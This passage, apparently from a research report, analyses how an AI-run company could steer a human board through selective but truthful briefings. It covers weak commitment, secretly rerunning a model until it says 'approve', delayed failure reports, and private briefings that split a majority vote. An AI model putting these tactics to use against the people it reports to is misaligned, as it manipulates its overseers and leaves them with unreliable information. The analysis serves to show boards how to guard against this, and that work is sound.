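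Unraveling fails altogether when the principal is unsure how much evidence exists and the briefer cannot prove that it has no more. In the pilot study example, the result is favorable for 80 percent of good projects and 30 percent of bad ones. If the company secretly runs a second pilot whenever the first is unfavorable, it can show the board one favorable result for 96 percent of good projects and 51 percent of bad ones. A board that thinks there was only one pilot then puts the probability that such a project is good at 0.53 and approves about 64 projects in 100. The correct probability is 0.45, so it should approve none. Even a rational board that allows for hidden pilots keeps approving if it thinks the chance that the company reruns unfavorable ones is below about 30 percent. It is hard to be confident that the chance is that low when an organization can rerun an analysis in minutes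 at almost no cost.

There is also evidence that people are not skeptical enough of silence. *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2019) describes a study by Mathios of salad dressings before and after a law required nutrition labels. Before the law, low-fat dressings carried labels but many high-fat ones did not. Sales of the fattiest dressings fell once labels became compulsory, so at least some buyers had not worked out what a missing label meant. Laboratory studies also find that receivers trust silence too much and that senders exploit this by staying silent.

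### A plan that binds only some of the time

Real organizations usually fall between full commitment and none. In Lipnowski and colleagues' model, the briefer announces an official reporting plan. With some probability the institution that writes the report is independent and follows the plan. Otherwise the briefer learns the state and sends whatever message it likes. The principal sees the message but doesn't know whether it came from the official plan or the briefer chose it freely.

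Let $c$ be the probability that the company's plan binds. When it doesn't, the company recommends approval whatever the state, so at least a fraction $1-c$ of bad projects get an "approve". The board will tolerate at most 3/7 of them. If $1-c$ is less than 3/7, the company can use its official plan to make up the difference. If the plan recommends a fraction $y$ of bad projects, the company sets

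$$c\,y + (1-c) = \tfrac{3}{7}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad y = 1 - \frac{4}{7c}.$$

The board then faces the same mixture as under full commitment and approves 60 projects in 100. This works until $c$ falls to $4/7$, or about 57 percent, where $y$ reaches zero. Below that, an "approve" isn't credible even if the official plan reveals everything, so the board rejects every project.

| Chance that the plan binds | Bad projects recommended under the official plan | Approvals in 100 | Correct decisions in 100 |
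|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 43% | 60 | 70 |
| 80% | 29% | 60 | 70 |
| 65% | 12% | 60 | 70 |
| 57% (4/7) | 0% | 60 | 70 |
| Below 4/7 | any | 0 | 70 |

The second column shows that as commitment weakens, the official plan has to become more honest to compensate. At 4/7, the plan is full disclosure. An auditor who read only the plan would find nothing to object to, even though the board would still approve 30 bad projects in every 100.

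For a prior $p$ and an approval threshold $t$, the lowest workable value of $c$ is $\frac{t-p}{t(1-p)}$. A board with a threshold of 0.9 would stop listening to a company whose plan was binding less than about 95 percent of the time. This minimum rises with $t$, so although a more cautious board gets better information, a smaller drop in $c$ is enough for the board to lose it.

Lipnowski and colleagues call the sudden drop a "collapse of trust". They prove that if the briefer benefits at all from commitment, a collapse occurs at some prior and some level of credibility. Collapses rarely occur very close to full commitment, so calculations that assume a perfectly bound briefer usually still hold when there is a small chance that it isn't bound.

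In the paper's main example, a weaker institution helps the principal. A country's leader wants a firm to invest as much as possible, and the central bank reports on an economy that is equally likely to be good or bad. The firm invests 2 units if the probability of a good economy is at least 3/4, nothing if it is below 1/4, and 1 unit in between. If the bank is fully independent, the leader has it send a favorable report in 3/4 of good economies and 1/4 of bad ones. The firm then invests 1.5 units on average and expects a profit of 1/4, the same as with no report.

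Suppose the bank is independent only two times in three. The firm would no longer trust a favorable report enough to make a large investment, so the leader has to order a report that reveals everything. Average investment falls to 1.33 and the firm's expected profit rises to 1/3. If the bank is independent any less often, the firm ignores its report and investment falls to 1. Lipnowski and colleagues call the middle case "productive mistrust".

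The board in the running example can't benefit in this way. Under full commitment, the central bank's unfavorable report could be more informative, since it leaves a 1/4 chance that the economy is good. The company's "reject" already leaves no uncertainty, because every project that gets one is bad. Weaker commitment therefore can't make the company reveal more bad news, and the board stays at 70 correct decisions until the company loses all influence.

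### A board that checks only how often each report occurs

A board may be able to count the grades a company gives its projects without seeing how the company assigns them. Lin and Liu (2022) model this situation in *Credible Persuasion* by letting the briefer depart from its announced plan in any way that leaves the frequency of each report unchanged. They call a plan *credible* if no such departure would benefit the briefer, given how the principal responds to each report.

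Their first example uses the same numbers as the board example, with a used-car dealer replacing the company and a buyer replacing the board. The best plan again passes 60 cars in 100, including all 30 good ones. But the dealer also values keeping a good car. It earns 2 from any sale, 1 from an unsold good car and nothing from an unsold bad one. If it keeps to its plan, it earns 120 on 100 cars. If it secretly fails the 30 good cars and passes 30 more bad ones, it earns 150. The buyer can't detect the switch, because the dealer still passes 60 cars, but can predict it. Lin and Liu show that no credible plan sells any cars.

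In the second example, a school grades students for an employer, with the same prior and threshold. The school earns 2 when a strong student gets a job and 1 when a weak one does. Swapping a strong student for a weak one now lowers the school's payoff by a point, so the best plan is credible and the school does as well as it would with full commitment. The two cases differ in whether the briefer gains more or less from a favorable decision when the state is good. With a yes-or-no decision, if a better state makes both sides favor "yes" more strongly, counting reports binds the briefer as well as full commitment would. If it makes the briefer favor "yes" less strongly and the principal favor it more strongly, the reports convey nothing useful.

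A company paid from the profits of approved projects is in the school's position, and one that could take a rejected good project to another buyer is in the dealer's. The company in the running example is in neither position, because it earns one point per approval whether the project is good or bad. Lin and Liu show that every plan is credible for such a briefer, since no swap can raise its payoff. If the board can check that 60 percent of reports read "approve", the company can get its 60 approvals.

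This last result is fragile because the company neither gains nor loses by swapping good projects for bad ones. If telling them apart takes any effort, the company would rather mark 60 projects "approve" at random, and the board's belief would return to 0.3. The board also benefits little from counting reports. The company had no influence before the board began counting, and counting restores the 60 approvals while leaving the board's accuracy at 70.

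### An experiment that varied commitment

These models predict different behavior at different levels of commitment, and Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022) tested the predictions in the published version of *Rules and Commitment in Communication*. The computer drew a ball at random from an urn holding two blue balls and one red one. A receiver earned $2 for guessing its color correctly, and a sender earned $2 whenever the receiver guessed red. A red ball corresponds to a good project, with a prior of 1/3 and a threshold of 1/2.

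In each round, the sender first used sliders to choose how often to send each of three messages ("red", "blue" or no statement) for each color of ball. The receiver saw this plan. Next, the sender learned the ball's color and could privately revise the plan for that color. Finally, the receiver made a guess for every message she might get. The message came from the original plan with a known probability, and otherwise from the revision.

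The six treatments combined three values of that probability (20, 80 and 100 percent) with two rules. The *unverifiable* rule let senders send any message, while the *verifiable* rule let them stay silent but not name the wrong color. The 384 subjects, all New York University undergraduates, each took part in one treatment and kept one role for 25 paid rounds, with a new partner each round. The analysis uses the last ten rounds, when subjects had some experience of the game.

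Fréchette and colleagues measured how informative each sender's messages were using the correlation between the ball's color and the guess a perfect Bayesian would make. A value of 0 means the messages were useless, and 1 means they revealed everything.

| Rule | Chance that the plan binds | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unverifiable | 20% | 0 | 0.00 |
| Unverifiable | 80% | 0.50 | 0.33 |
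| Unverifiable | 100% | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| Verifiable | 20% | 1 | 0.90 |
| Verifiable | 80% | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Verifiable | 100% | 0.50 | 0.77 |

As the theory predicts, more commitment made unverifiable messages more informative and verifiable ones less so. The senders' revisions are better evidence that they understood the incentives. In the unverifiable treatment with 80 percent commitment, the plans they announced scored 0.43 and their private revisions scored 0.02. They had promised to identify some blue balls as blue, but called them red when they could revise the plan. Receivers also adjusted, paying close attention to the announced plan when it was fully binding and almost none when it was binding one time in five.

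The sizes of the effects fit the theory less well. With full commitment, banning false statements should make no difference, because the sender can reach the same outcome by silence as by lying. In the experiment, the ban more than doubled informativeness, from 0.34 to 0.77. Fréchette and colleagues attribute most of this gap to "commitment-blind" senders, who behaved in the first stage as though they had no commitment. In the unverifiable treatment with 80 percent commitment, 30 percent of the strategies amounted to saying "red" every time in both stages, which persuades nobody. In the matching verifiable treatment, 33 percent showed every red ball and stayed silent about every blue one, which fully reveals the ball's color. The same mistake therefore lowers informativeness when senders can lie and raises it when they can't. Another 46 percent of the strategies in the unverifiable treatment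 were close to the theory, with a score of 0.51 against a prediction of 0.50.

Dislike of lying would not explain the pattern, since honest senders would have made the unverifiable messages *more* informative than predicted. The receivers' errors don't explain much of it either, since the gap would have been only about a third as large if senders had responded optimally to the receivers they faced. A statistical model that includes both the different types of sender and random mistakes reproduces 70 to 80 percent of the gap.

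The receivers' errors also matter because the company's best plan relies on a board that approves at exactly 0.5. A simpler treatment with 70 subjects, full commitment and only two messages shows this more clearly. When the evidence put the probability of red at a half or more, receivers guessed red 57 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent when it was below a half. The 2019 version of the paper mentions two other experiments, by Nguyen and by Au and Li, in which receivers at a posterior of exactly 0.5 chose the sender's preferred action only about half the time. Individual receivers were fairly consistent, but their thresholds differed widely, with some needing much more evidence than a Bayesian would and others much less. A sender facing such receivers still did best by hiding some of the truth, but had to reveal more than would be optimal in theory.

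The *Supplement to "Rules and Commitment in Communication"* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2022) also reports what happened when receivers became harder to persuade. Another 72 subjects played a version with full commitment in which a correct guess of red paid the receiver only 67 cents, which raised her threshold to 3/4. Senders gave this more demanding receiver more information, though much less than the theory predicts. Information, measured as the difference between the average posterior when the ball was red and when it was blue, rose from 0.30 to 0.42, compared with a predicted rise from 0.25 to 0.63.

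The evidence about receivers seems more likely than the evidence about senders to apply to a board and an AI-run company, because the board is human, though its members have more than $2 at stake and more than a few seconds to think. Commitment blindness is a failure by students to use a power they had, and a company that can solve a linear program may not share it. The large benefit from banning false statements came mostly from that failure, so a board shouldn't count on the same benefit.

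### What could bind an AI organization

Researchers disagree about whether AI systems can commit at all. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, whose main results concern users who consult several AI systems, assume that they can. In their model, each AI designer commits to a rule for continuing any conversation, and the user knows the rule. They say that this represents fixing the weights of one version of a language model and deploying it. (The weights are the numbers that training sets and that determine how a model responds.)

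There is a good case for treating an AI model as bound to its reporting plan. With fixed weights, instructions and sampling settings, a model gives every possible output a definite probability for every input, as a reporting plan does. Its designers settle those probabilities before anyone knows which projects will come up. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) similarly treats training from human feedback, in which a model learns to produce text that people rate highly, as the process that selects a persuasive reporting plan. On this view, what a model tells its users is closer to Bayesian persuasion than to cheap talk.

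Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, take the opposite view. They model AI advice as cheap talk because language models communicate after they have seen the relevant facts and "cannot commit to an externally verified signaling policy". (The models they tested were much more forthcoming than cheap-talk theory predicts, but that is evidence about what models do, not about what binds them.)

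The two sides describe different briefers. Collina and colleagues treat the briefer as the designer, who acts before the facts are known, while Hasani Balyani and colleagues treat it as the deployed model, which acts afterward. An AI-run company is a third case, because it can use a fixed model and still choose which documents the model reads, how to word the request, which version to use and whether to keep the answer.

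The last of these is enough to undo the commitment. Suppose the company uses a fixed model that recommends every good project and, at random, 3/7 of the bad ones. If the company runs the model again whenever the first answer is "reject", and the two answers are independent, a bad project gets an "approve" 67 percent of the time, even though the model's weights haven't changed. The board's correct posterior falls from 0.5 to 0.39, and a board that knew about the second run would reject. Checking the commitment therefore means finding out how much of the process that turns facts into a briefing is fixed before the facts arrive, and who could change the rest.

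Fixing the weights also doesn't show the board what the plan is. A model that recommends every project is as fixed as one that recommends only the good ones. The basic theory assumes that the principal knows the plan, but the plan's probabilities can't be read directly from the weights. Someone has to measure them by testing the model on projects whose quality is known.

*Published procedures* are only the official plan in Lipnowski and colleagues' model, so their value depends on how often the company follows them. *The Compliance Gap* takes its name from AI systems that promise to follow instructions about process and then don't. It argues that if a system's words don't reflect some part of its behavior, even a perfectly rational reader can't learn about that part from the words. *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (2025) tries to do without advance commitment by having a language model describe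 its own reporting plan during the conversation. This may well make a model more persuasive. But a company that would write "approve" on a bad project could just as easily write a false description of its plan, so the description binds the company only if someone else can check it.

The remaining possibility is a *long record*. *Algorithmic Persuasion with No Externalities* (2016) gives the usual argument that commitment can arise by itself when the same two parties deal with each other over a long period, because the briefer wants to keep its credibility. If the board stopped believing the company, the company would lose 60 approvals in every 100 future cases, far more than the one extra approval it could gain today.

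The extra approval is hard to notice. Even under the company's best plan, half of all approved projects turn out bad, so no single failure proves that the company broke its word. The board can only compare frequencies over time. If exactly half of approved projects are good, the share in a record of 100 approvals will typically be about five points above or below 50 percent. A board that judged the company on that record alone would conclude about half the time that its recommendations weren't worth following. *Designing Inferable Signaling Schemes for Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) studies principals who must infer the plan from past reports. It finds that plans designed for a principal who already knows them do worse, and that the briefer can do better with plans that are easier to infer. A company that relies on its record therefore has another reason to leave a safety margin above the threshold.

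Some boards never learn how their projects turned out, or learn only years later. *Dynamic Cheap Talk without Feedback* (2026) analyzes long relationships in which the principal sees messages but no outcomes. It partly characterizes what the two sides can achieve using a one-shot model that fixes only the frequency of each message. This restriction is close to Lin and Liu's condition. A long record without outcomes can therefore bind a company that wants approvals for their own sake, but it does not bind one that would rather have bad projects approved than good ones.

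The principal's ability to punish the briefer might also substitute for commitment. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) proves that, in the game it studies, a briefer without commitment can get its full persuasion payoff in some equilibrium if the principal has a "punishing action". When the briefer's aims are transparent, the action it likes least can be the punishing action, and a board can always punish by rejecting.

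A record also applies only to the system that produced it. If the company replaces its model, rewrites the model's instructions or changes the documents it feeds the model, the old frequencies describe the previous reporting plan, and the board has to start counting again.

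## Extending the calculation to many decisions, long projects and boards

So far the board has acted as a single person, making one decision at a time from one report. Real boards approve projects in batches, supervise them for years and have several members, and each of these changes how far a company can steer the board. As before, the company is bound to a reporting plan that the board knows.

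### Many decisions at once

When a board considers a batch of projects, it may learn something about one project from another. Yachbes and Tardos calculate how much this can help a user whose AI system has aims of its own. The user answers $n$ yes-or-no questions. She knows how likely each combination of true answers is and earns a point for each question she gets right. The AI system sees all the true answers, commits to a reporting plan, and earns a point for every "yes" she gives, right or wrong.

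For the board, each question is a project and "yes" means approval. A good project still earns the two sides at most two points between them, and a bad one earns exactly one. If $R$ is the expected number of correct decisions, $S$ the expected number of approvals and $P$ the expected number of good projects, then

$$R + S \le n + P.$$

For 100 projects with a prior of 0.3 each, the limit is 130, as before.

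If the projects are independent, the company can apply its best single-project plan to each one. For every 100 projects, it again wins 60 approvals and the board again makes 70 correct decisions. A report on one project contains no information about the others, so having a batch doesn't help the board.

The same holds for independent projects with any mixture of priors. If the company treats every project separately, it can win at most $M$ approvals, where $M$ is the sum of $\min(1, 2p_i)$ over the projects' priors $p_i$. The board's score from the prior alone, $R_0$, equals $n + P - M$. If the company wins $M$ approvals, the inequality limits the board's score to at most $R_0$. The board can score above $R_0$ only if the company wins fewer than $M$ approvals, and its gain is at most the shortfall.

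Correlation can cause a shortfall, because a report that raises the board's confidence in one project may lower its confidence in another. Yachbes and Tardos limit the shortfall with a plan that works for any pattern of correlation. The company lists which projects are good, draws a second list at random from the prior, and gives the board both without revealing which is real. Both lists follow the same prior, so the board gives each a probability of 0.5 of being real. Any project that is good on at least one list therefore reaches the approval threshold. With a prior of 0.3, this happens for $1 - 0.7^2$, or 51 percent, of projects.

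The company's best plan must do at least as well as this one, so it wins at least 51 approvals in 100. The board therefore makes at most 130 − 51 = 79 correct decisions, however the projects are related.

For any set of priors, the two-list plan wins at least $(M+P)/2$ approvals. Putting this into the inequality gives

$$R \le n + P - \frac{M+P}{2} = \frac{n + R_0}{2}.$$

The user would make $n - R_0$ mistakes if she relied on the prior alone, and a briefing from a misaligned AI system removes at most half of them. Since guessing from the prior is right at least half the time, her score can rise by a factor of at most 3/2. The bound equals 3/2 only when every question is a coin toss, in which case she could go from 50 correct answers in 100 to 75.

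Weak correlation helps her very little. If every combination of good and bad projects is at least 90 percent as likely as it would be with independent projects, the board gains at most 10 percent of $M$, or six correct decisions in 100.

Yachbes and Tardos also construct an example with six questions in which the user's score rises. There are six possible answer sheets, written with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The third question has a 40 percent chance of being "yes", and the other five have even odds. From the prior alone, the user gets 3.1 answers right on average. The AI system's ceiling $M$ is 5.8, but the system can't average more than 5, because the third answer is "yes" only on sheets where the last three are all "no", and the one sheet that could balance them, 010111, isn't common enough. Under the following plan, each report narrows the possibilities to two equally likely sheets,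 and the user answers "yes" wherever either sheet has a "yes".

| Possible sheets after the report | How often | "Yes" answers | Correct answers on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100101 or 100110 | 20% | 4 | 5 |
| 001000 or 010111 | 40% | 5 | 3.5 |
| 100011 or 111000 | 20% | 5 | 4 |
| 010111 or 111000 | 20% | 6 | 3.5 |

The user averages 3.9 correct answers, up from 3.1. The gain of 0.8 equals the amount by which the AI system falls short of 5.8. The ratio of 3.9 to 3.1 is 39/31, or about 1.26. The maximum ratio is between 39/31 and 3/2, and Yachbes and Tardos leave its exact value open.

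In this example, the AI system could do equally well by saying nothing. A user who breaks ties in its favor would then answer "yes" to the five even-odds questions and "no" to the third, so the system would still average 5, but she would get only 3.1 right. The system therefore has no reason to prefer the plan that helps her. The 3/2 bound limits how much a user can gain from a misaligned briefer but doesn't guarantee that she gains anything.

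### Truthful reports that arrive late

After approving a project, a board has to keep deciding whether to continue it. Suppose a project starts out sound and fails at a rate of 10 percent a year, so it stays sound for ten years on average. The company sees the failure at once, but the board doesn't. The board gains a point for each year that a sound project runs and loses a point for each year that a failed one runs, so it stops a project once the chance that it has failed passes 0.5. The company wants every project to run as long as possible.

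With no reports, the chance that the project has failed after $t$ years is $1 - e^{-0.1t}$. The board stops the project when this chance reaches 0.5, after $\ln 2 / 0.1$, or 6.9 years. If the company reports failure as soon as it happens, the project runs for ten years on average.

*Beeps* (Ely, 2017) analyzes this kind of problem, and the best plan is a truthful report that arrives late. Suppose the board learns of a failure 6.9 years after it happens. If the board has heard nothing, it knows the project was sound 6.9 years ago. The chance that the project has failed since is 0.5, and stays there until a report comes. The project therefore runs until the report arrives, which takes 16.9 years on average.

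| Reports of failure | Average run (years) | Sound years | Failed years | Board's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.9 | 5.0 | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| Immediate | 10.0 | 10.0 | 0 | 10.0 |
| 6.9 years late | 16.9 | 10.0 | 6.9 | 3.1 |

The late reports give the company ten more years than silence would and leave the board's score unchanged, as the company's best plan did for a single decision. An annual audit that described the project's condition 6.9 years earlier would have this effect, even if every statement in it were true. The delay depends on how fast projects fail and how cautious the board is. If projects failed at 10 percent a month, the delay would be 6.9 months. A board that stopped at a 20 percent chance of failure would tolerate a delay of only 2.2 years.

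Random gaps in reporting also prolong a project, though by less. In the online appendix, Ely gives a formula for an alarm that catches each fault with a fixed probability. If new faults keep arriving at 10 percent a year and the alarm catches 80 percent of them, the project runs for 11.7 years on average. This is longer than with a perfect alarm, because the alarm usually works and so the board is reassured when it hears nothing.

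The delayed plan applies the logic of concavification at every moment. While the chance of failure is below 0.5, the company reveals nothing. Once the chance reaches 0.5, the company reports failures just often enough that its silence keeps the chance at 0.5. If the board begins with a 0.7 chance that the project has already failed, the company starts with the best plan for a single decision. The board then continues 60 percent of such projects, each with a 0.5 chance of having failed, and the company follows the delayed plan from there.

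Some failed projects recover. Ely's appendix covers this case too, for projects that would spend more than half their time in a failed state. After the board has paused a project, the company announces every recovery as soon as it happens, and sometimes announces one that hasn't happened. It mixes in just enough false announcements that the board restarts the project at even odds. (The announcement has to be worded as a test result, with known error rates, if it is to be true.)

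Ely assumes a short-sighted decision maker. As Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, describe the model, she chooses each action to maximize her current payoff, without considering what she might learn later. One might hope that a patient board would escape, but in this example it doesn't. A patient board can secure a score of 3.1 by ignoring every report. A project has only ten sound years on average, so a score of at least 3.1 allows at most 6.9 failed years, and the longest possible run is still 16.9 years. The late reports reach that limit. A patient board also has no reason to stop sooner, since each extra year at even odds is worth zero to it on average. (This assumes that the board values later years as much as earlier ones.)

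### Persuading a board to wait

The company can also persuade a patient board to continue a project by promising future information. Suppose a project is already running and has a 0.3 chance of being good. A good project gains the board a point a year for seven years, while a bad one loses a point for every year it runs. On the prior alone, the board would stop the project today. But suppose the company promises to reveal the truth in three years. If the board waits, the chance that the project is good adds 0.3 × 7 = 2.1 points to its expected total, and the chance that it is bad subtracts 0.7 × 3 = 2.1. These cancel, so the board is just willing to wait.

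After three years, the company would like to break its promise to reveal the truth, because keeping it lets only 30 projects in 100 continue, while switching to its best plan for a single decision lets 60 continue. The board gains nothing from the report under that plan. A board that foresees the switch therefore has no reason to accept three years of losses, and it stops the project at once.

Orlov, Skrzypacz and Zryumov (2020), in *Persuading the Principal to Wait*, study a richer version of this problem, in which a principal chooses when to take a step she can't reverse. Her payoff depends on a public condition that keeps changing, such as the size of a market, and on a hidden fact that the briefer can investigate. The briefer can choose to stay ignorant but must disclose whatever it finds. If it wants her to wait and can commit to future disclosures, its best plan is to reveal everything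 after a delay.

Without that commitment, the outcome depends on how biased the briefer is toward waiting. If the bias is small, the briefer will eventually want her to act too, and full disclosure at that point serves them both, so she can trust the promise and benefits from it. If the bias is large, the briefer "pipets" information, staying quiet while she is content to wait and running a noisy test when she is about to act. The test either leads her to act or reassures her just enough to keep waiting. She ends up no better off than if the briefer had told her nothing, while the briefer still gains some delay.

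Orlov and colleagues apply their model to drug recalls. A company that doesn't bear the full cost of a harmful drug has a reason to run trials that are unlikely to detect the harm. They suggest that hiring an outside research organization can supply the commitment the company lacks, and they predict that outsourced trials are more informative but come later. A board that accepts a company's offer of an independent review may well learn more, but it also gives the company more time.

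A bias toward acting early, by contrast, leads to immediate disclosure. Suppose a product manager wants a launch approved quickly and can't commit to staying quiet. The executive who decides knows that more studies are coming, so she waits for them. This gives the manager a reason to run them sooner, which gives her a stronger reason to wait, until he discloses everything at once. He can even do worse than if he had no information to offer. So when a company can't commit to what it will disclose later, its board can expect more candor about a project the company is impatient to start than about one it is reluctant to stop.

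Briefers also differ in how much they mind an unpredictable stopping time. Chen and Liu (2026) find that this attitude to risk determines whether gradual or one-shot disclosure is better for the briefer, who has to weigh a later average stopping time against greater uncertainty about it.

A company may instead want to prolong the board's deliberation. *Engagement Maximization* (Hébert and Zhong, 2026) models a platform that wants to hold the attention of a user who can process only so much information and may leave at any time. The platform does best by sending rare but decisive signals and leaving the user as uncertain as she was at the start until one arrives. Unlike the promise to reveal the truth in three years, this strategy works just as well if the platform can't commit to its future behavior.

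### Separate briefings for each member

Suppose now that the board has three members and decides by majority vote. Each member has a prior of 0.3 and a threshold of 0.5, and sees only her own briefing. She knows how often it recommends approval for good and for bad projects, and she votes on that basis alone.

A single principal would tolerate wrong "approve" recommendations on 30 of the 70 bad projects. Each of the three board members would tolerate the same number, so the company can distribute 90 wrong recommendations among them. A bad project needs only two "approve" recommendations to pass, so the company can get 45 bad projects approved.

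| Members who receive "approve" | Good projects (of 30) | Bad projects (of 70) |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 30 | 0 |
| A and B only | 0 | 15 |
| A and C only | 0 | 15 |
| B and C only | 0 | 15 |
| None | 0 | 25 |

Each member receives "approve" for 60 projects, of which 30 are good, so she is right to think that a project recommended to her is equally likely to be good or bad. But the board approves 75 projects and makes only 55 correct decisions, compared with 70 if it had received no briefing. The guarantee against losing on average fails here, even though each member has interpreted her own briefing correctly.

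Larger boards do worse. With five members, three misleading recommendations are enough to get a bad project approved, so the company can win approval for 50 of the 70 bad projects. The board then approves 80 of every 100 projects and makes the correct decision on 50 of the 100. As the number of members grows, approvals approach 90 and correct decisions approach 40.

A more careful member would realize that her vote decides the outcome only when the other two are split. Under this plan, all three members are told to approve a good project, so the other two are never split on one. If her vote is decisive and she has been told to approve, the project must be bad. She should therefore reject it, so the plan fails.

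*Discriminatory Persuasion* (Chan, Li and Wang, 2015) solves the company's problem when members reason this way. It requires that more "approve" recommendations always be better news about the project. Under that condition, the company does best by sending "approve" to exactly two members for each project it wants passed, so that both votes are decisive. Among the projects where a member's "approve" vote is decisive, at least half must be good. Adding this up over the three members counts every approved project twice, so approved bad projects can't outnumber approved good ones. The company can again get at most 60 approvals, with 70 correct decisions, as if it had given all three members the same briefing.

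This protection depends on the members having equal thresholds. Suppose they are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. With one shared briefing, the company aims at the middle member and gets 60 approvals, leaving the most easily persuaded member more convinced than she needs to be. Chan and colleagues show that private briefings let the company use that surplus. It can form some majorities with the most skeptical member, and nobody can tell which majority she belongs to. Their formula gives about 65 approvals and 65 correct decisions, so these members do worse than with no briefing even though each considers when her vote matters. (The count treats both kinds of mistake equally, as the middle member does.)

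The most easily persuaded member votes for every bad project that passes. In *Pivotal persuasion*, Chan, Gupta and colleagues (2019) find a similar pattern when members differ in how much they personally lose by voting for the proposal. Those who lose less are more likely to support it when it is the wrong choice.

There are also equilibria with far more approvals. If a member expects the other two to approve everything, her vote never matters, so she loses nothing by approving too. For the same reason, it is also an equilibrium for all three members to reject everything. Chan and colleagues exclude such outcomes by assuming that no member uses a voting rule when another would never do worse and would sometimes do better.

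That assumption isn't enough once they drop the condition that more "approve" recommendations must be better news. Suppose the company recommends approval to all three members for 99 projects in 100, chosen without regard to quality, and follows the careful two-member plan for the remaining one. A member who receives "approve" knows that her vote matters only in the careful case, where the recommendation is good enough to follow, so she always follows it. The board approves 99.6 percent of projects, and about 30 percent of those approvals are correct.

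Heese and Lauermann, in *The Bayes Correlated Equilibria of Large Elections*, prove a stronger result for large majority elections. Even when voters have their own information and would otherwise reach the right decision, someone who sends them additional private signals can make any outcome in any state an equilibrium. The sender doesn't need detailed knowledge of the voters' preferences. But a board is much smaller than an electorate, and people may not reach an equilibrium just because it exists. For three members with equal thresholds, the theory gives 75 approvals if they take their briefings at face value. If they reason about their votes, it gives anything from 60 to nearly 100 under the company's plans. The theory doesn't determine which would happen on a real board.

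All of these plans work only if members do not compare briefings. Under the plan that wins 75 approvals, three "approve" recommendations prove that a project is good and two prove that it is bad, so members who pooled their briefings would have full disclosure. If the company expected them to do this, it would return to one briefing for everyone and get 60 approvals. Requiring a unanimous vote has the same effect, because the only group that can pass a proposal is then the whole board, which leaves the company nothing to hide about who is in that group.

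### One briefing for members who disagree

Giving every member the same briefing doesn't fully protect a board whose members have different interests. Alonso and Câmara (2016), in *Persuading Voters*, give an example with three voters. If a proposal passes, one voter gains 1.1 and the other two lose 1 each, and each voter is equally likely to be the winner. Without information, each voter expects to lose 0.3, so all three vote against it. With full disclosure, the two losers vote it down.

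The politician who wants the proposal passed arranges a study that publicly identifies one voter who will not benefit. The other two now have even odds of gaining 1.1 or losing 1, so they both vote in favor. The proposal always passes, and every voter loses 0.3 on average, even though the study is accurate. If the voters were board members representing three divisions of a company, a briefing that accurately named one division with nothing to gain would have the same effect.

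Alonso and Câmara show that a majority can also lose when all the voters would agree under full disclosure, so the loss doesn't require voters who would disagree even if they knew all the facts. Suppose that among 100 projects, 30 are good, 20 are flawed and 50 are ruinous. Approving a good project gains each member one point, and the members' losses from approving the others are as follows.

| Member | Loss from a flawed project | Loss from a ruinous project |
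|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 4 |
| B | 1.9 | 2 |
| C | 0.4 | 1 |

All three members would approve only the good projects if they could identify them, and would reject everything if they had no information. The company publishes one of three reports on each project. The first covers 10 good and 20 flawed projects, which A and C vote to approve. The second covers 20 good and 10 ruinous projects, which B and C vote to approve. The third covers the remaining 40 ruinous projects, which everyone votes to reject.

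The board approves 60 projects. Compared with rejecting everything, A loses 20 points and B loses 28, while C gains 12. The company exploits the fact that A minds ruinous projects far more than flawed ones, while B minds both about equally. Each report persuades either A or B, and C supplies the other vote.

If approval required all three votes, the company would have to satisfy A and B with the same report. Its best plan would get the 30 good projects approved along with about 16 flawed ones, and no ruinous ones. A would gain about 22 points, B would break even and C would gain about 24, so none of them would do worse than under majority rule.

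Alonso and Câmara prove that if members rank the states in the same order and would agree under full disclosure, each member does at least as well under unanimity as under any other voting rule. If members rank the states alike but would disagree about some decisions, unanimity may block the proposal too often for some of them. Even then, if the board would reject the proposal without a briefing, most members do at least as well under any stricter rule as under simple majority. More generally, no member loses on average from a public briefing under unanimity, while under simple majority at least half the members are no better off with the briefing than without it.

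### When members also inform each other

In all these examples, the members know only what the briefer tells them. *Designing AI-Mediated Communication in Teams* (Sinchaisri and Wang, 2026) considers people who have their own information. Two regional managers each know whether local conditions call for expansion or contraction, and each privately favors a stronger or weaker response than headquarters does. They also want their plans to match. An AI assistant that shares the firm's aims has a company-wide forecast, which determines how large the response should be. It tells both managers something about the forecast, passes their replies between them unchanged, and lets them choose their own actions.

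A more precise forecast can make the managers less frank with each other. When the forecast is high, a manager who favors a moderate response gains by claiming to want a stronger one, because the claim changes what the other manager does. The other manager then stops believing such claims, and the two can credibly exchange only facts about local conditions. If coordination matters relatively little, the firm wants them to keep sharing their preferences, so it has the assistant make forecasts less precise near the level where a manager starts to gain from exaggerating.

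In Sinchaisri and Wang's example, forecasts range from 1.01 to 1.35, and exaggeration becomes worthwhile above 1.2. The assistant gives the same report for every forecast between about 1.10 and 1.30 and reveals the rest exactly. By the paper's formulas, the firm does better than if the managers talked directly with no forecast, but both managers do worse, each losing nearly twice what the firm gains per manager. Above 1.30, the managers no longer learn each other's preferences, and that information is worth more to them than to the firm. When coordination matters more, the firm prefers to reveal the whole forecast, and everyone benefits.

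None of this depends on a flaw in the assistant or in the managers' reasoning. Sinchaisri and Wang note that a human intermediary with the same information and ability to commit could do the same. They also consider the case where both managers must agree to use the assistant before they learn their local conditions. If the firm's preferred policy would leave the managers worse off, the firm has to be vague about a wider range of forecasts to win their agreement. The managers then learn less about the project and more about each other, so a right to refuse protects their interests without making the assistant more open about the forecast.

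## Checking whether AI systems can steer by choosing true evidence

The calculations so far assume that the company has what it needs to win 60 approvals in 100. It knows which projects are good, what the board believed before reading the briefing, and how confident the board must be before it approves. It can also work out the best plan and write briefings that follow it. An AI system could lack any of this knowledge or fail at either task.

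### What the company needs to know

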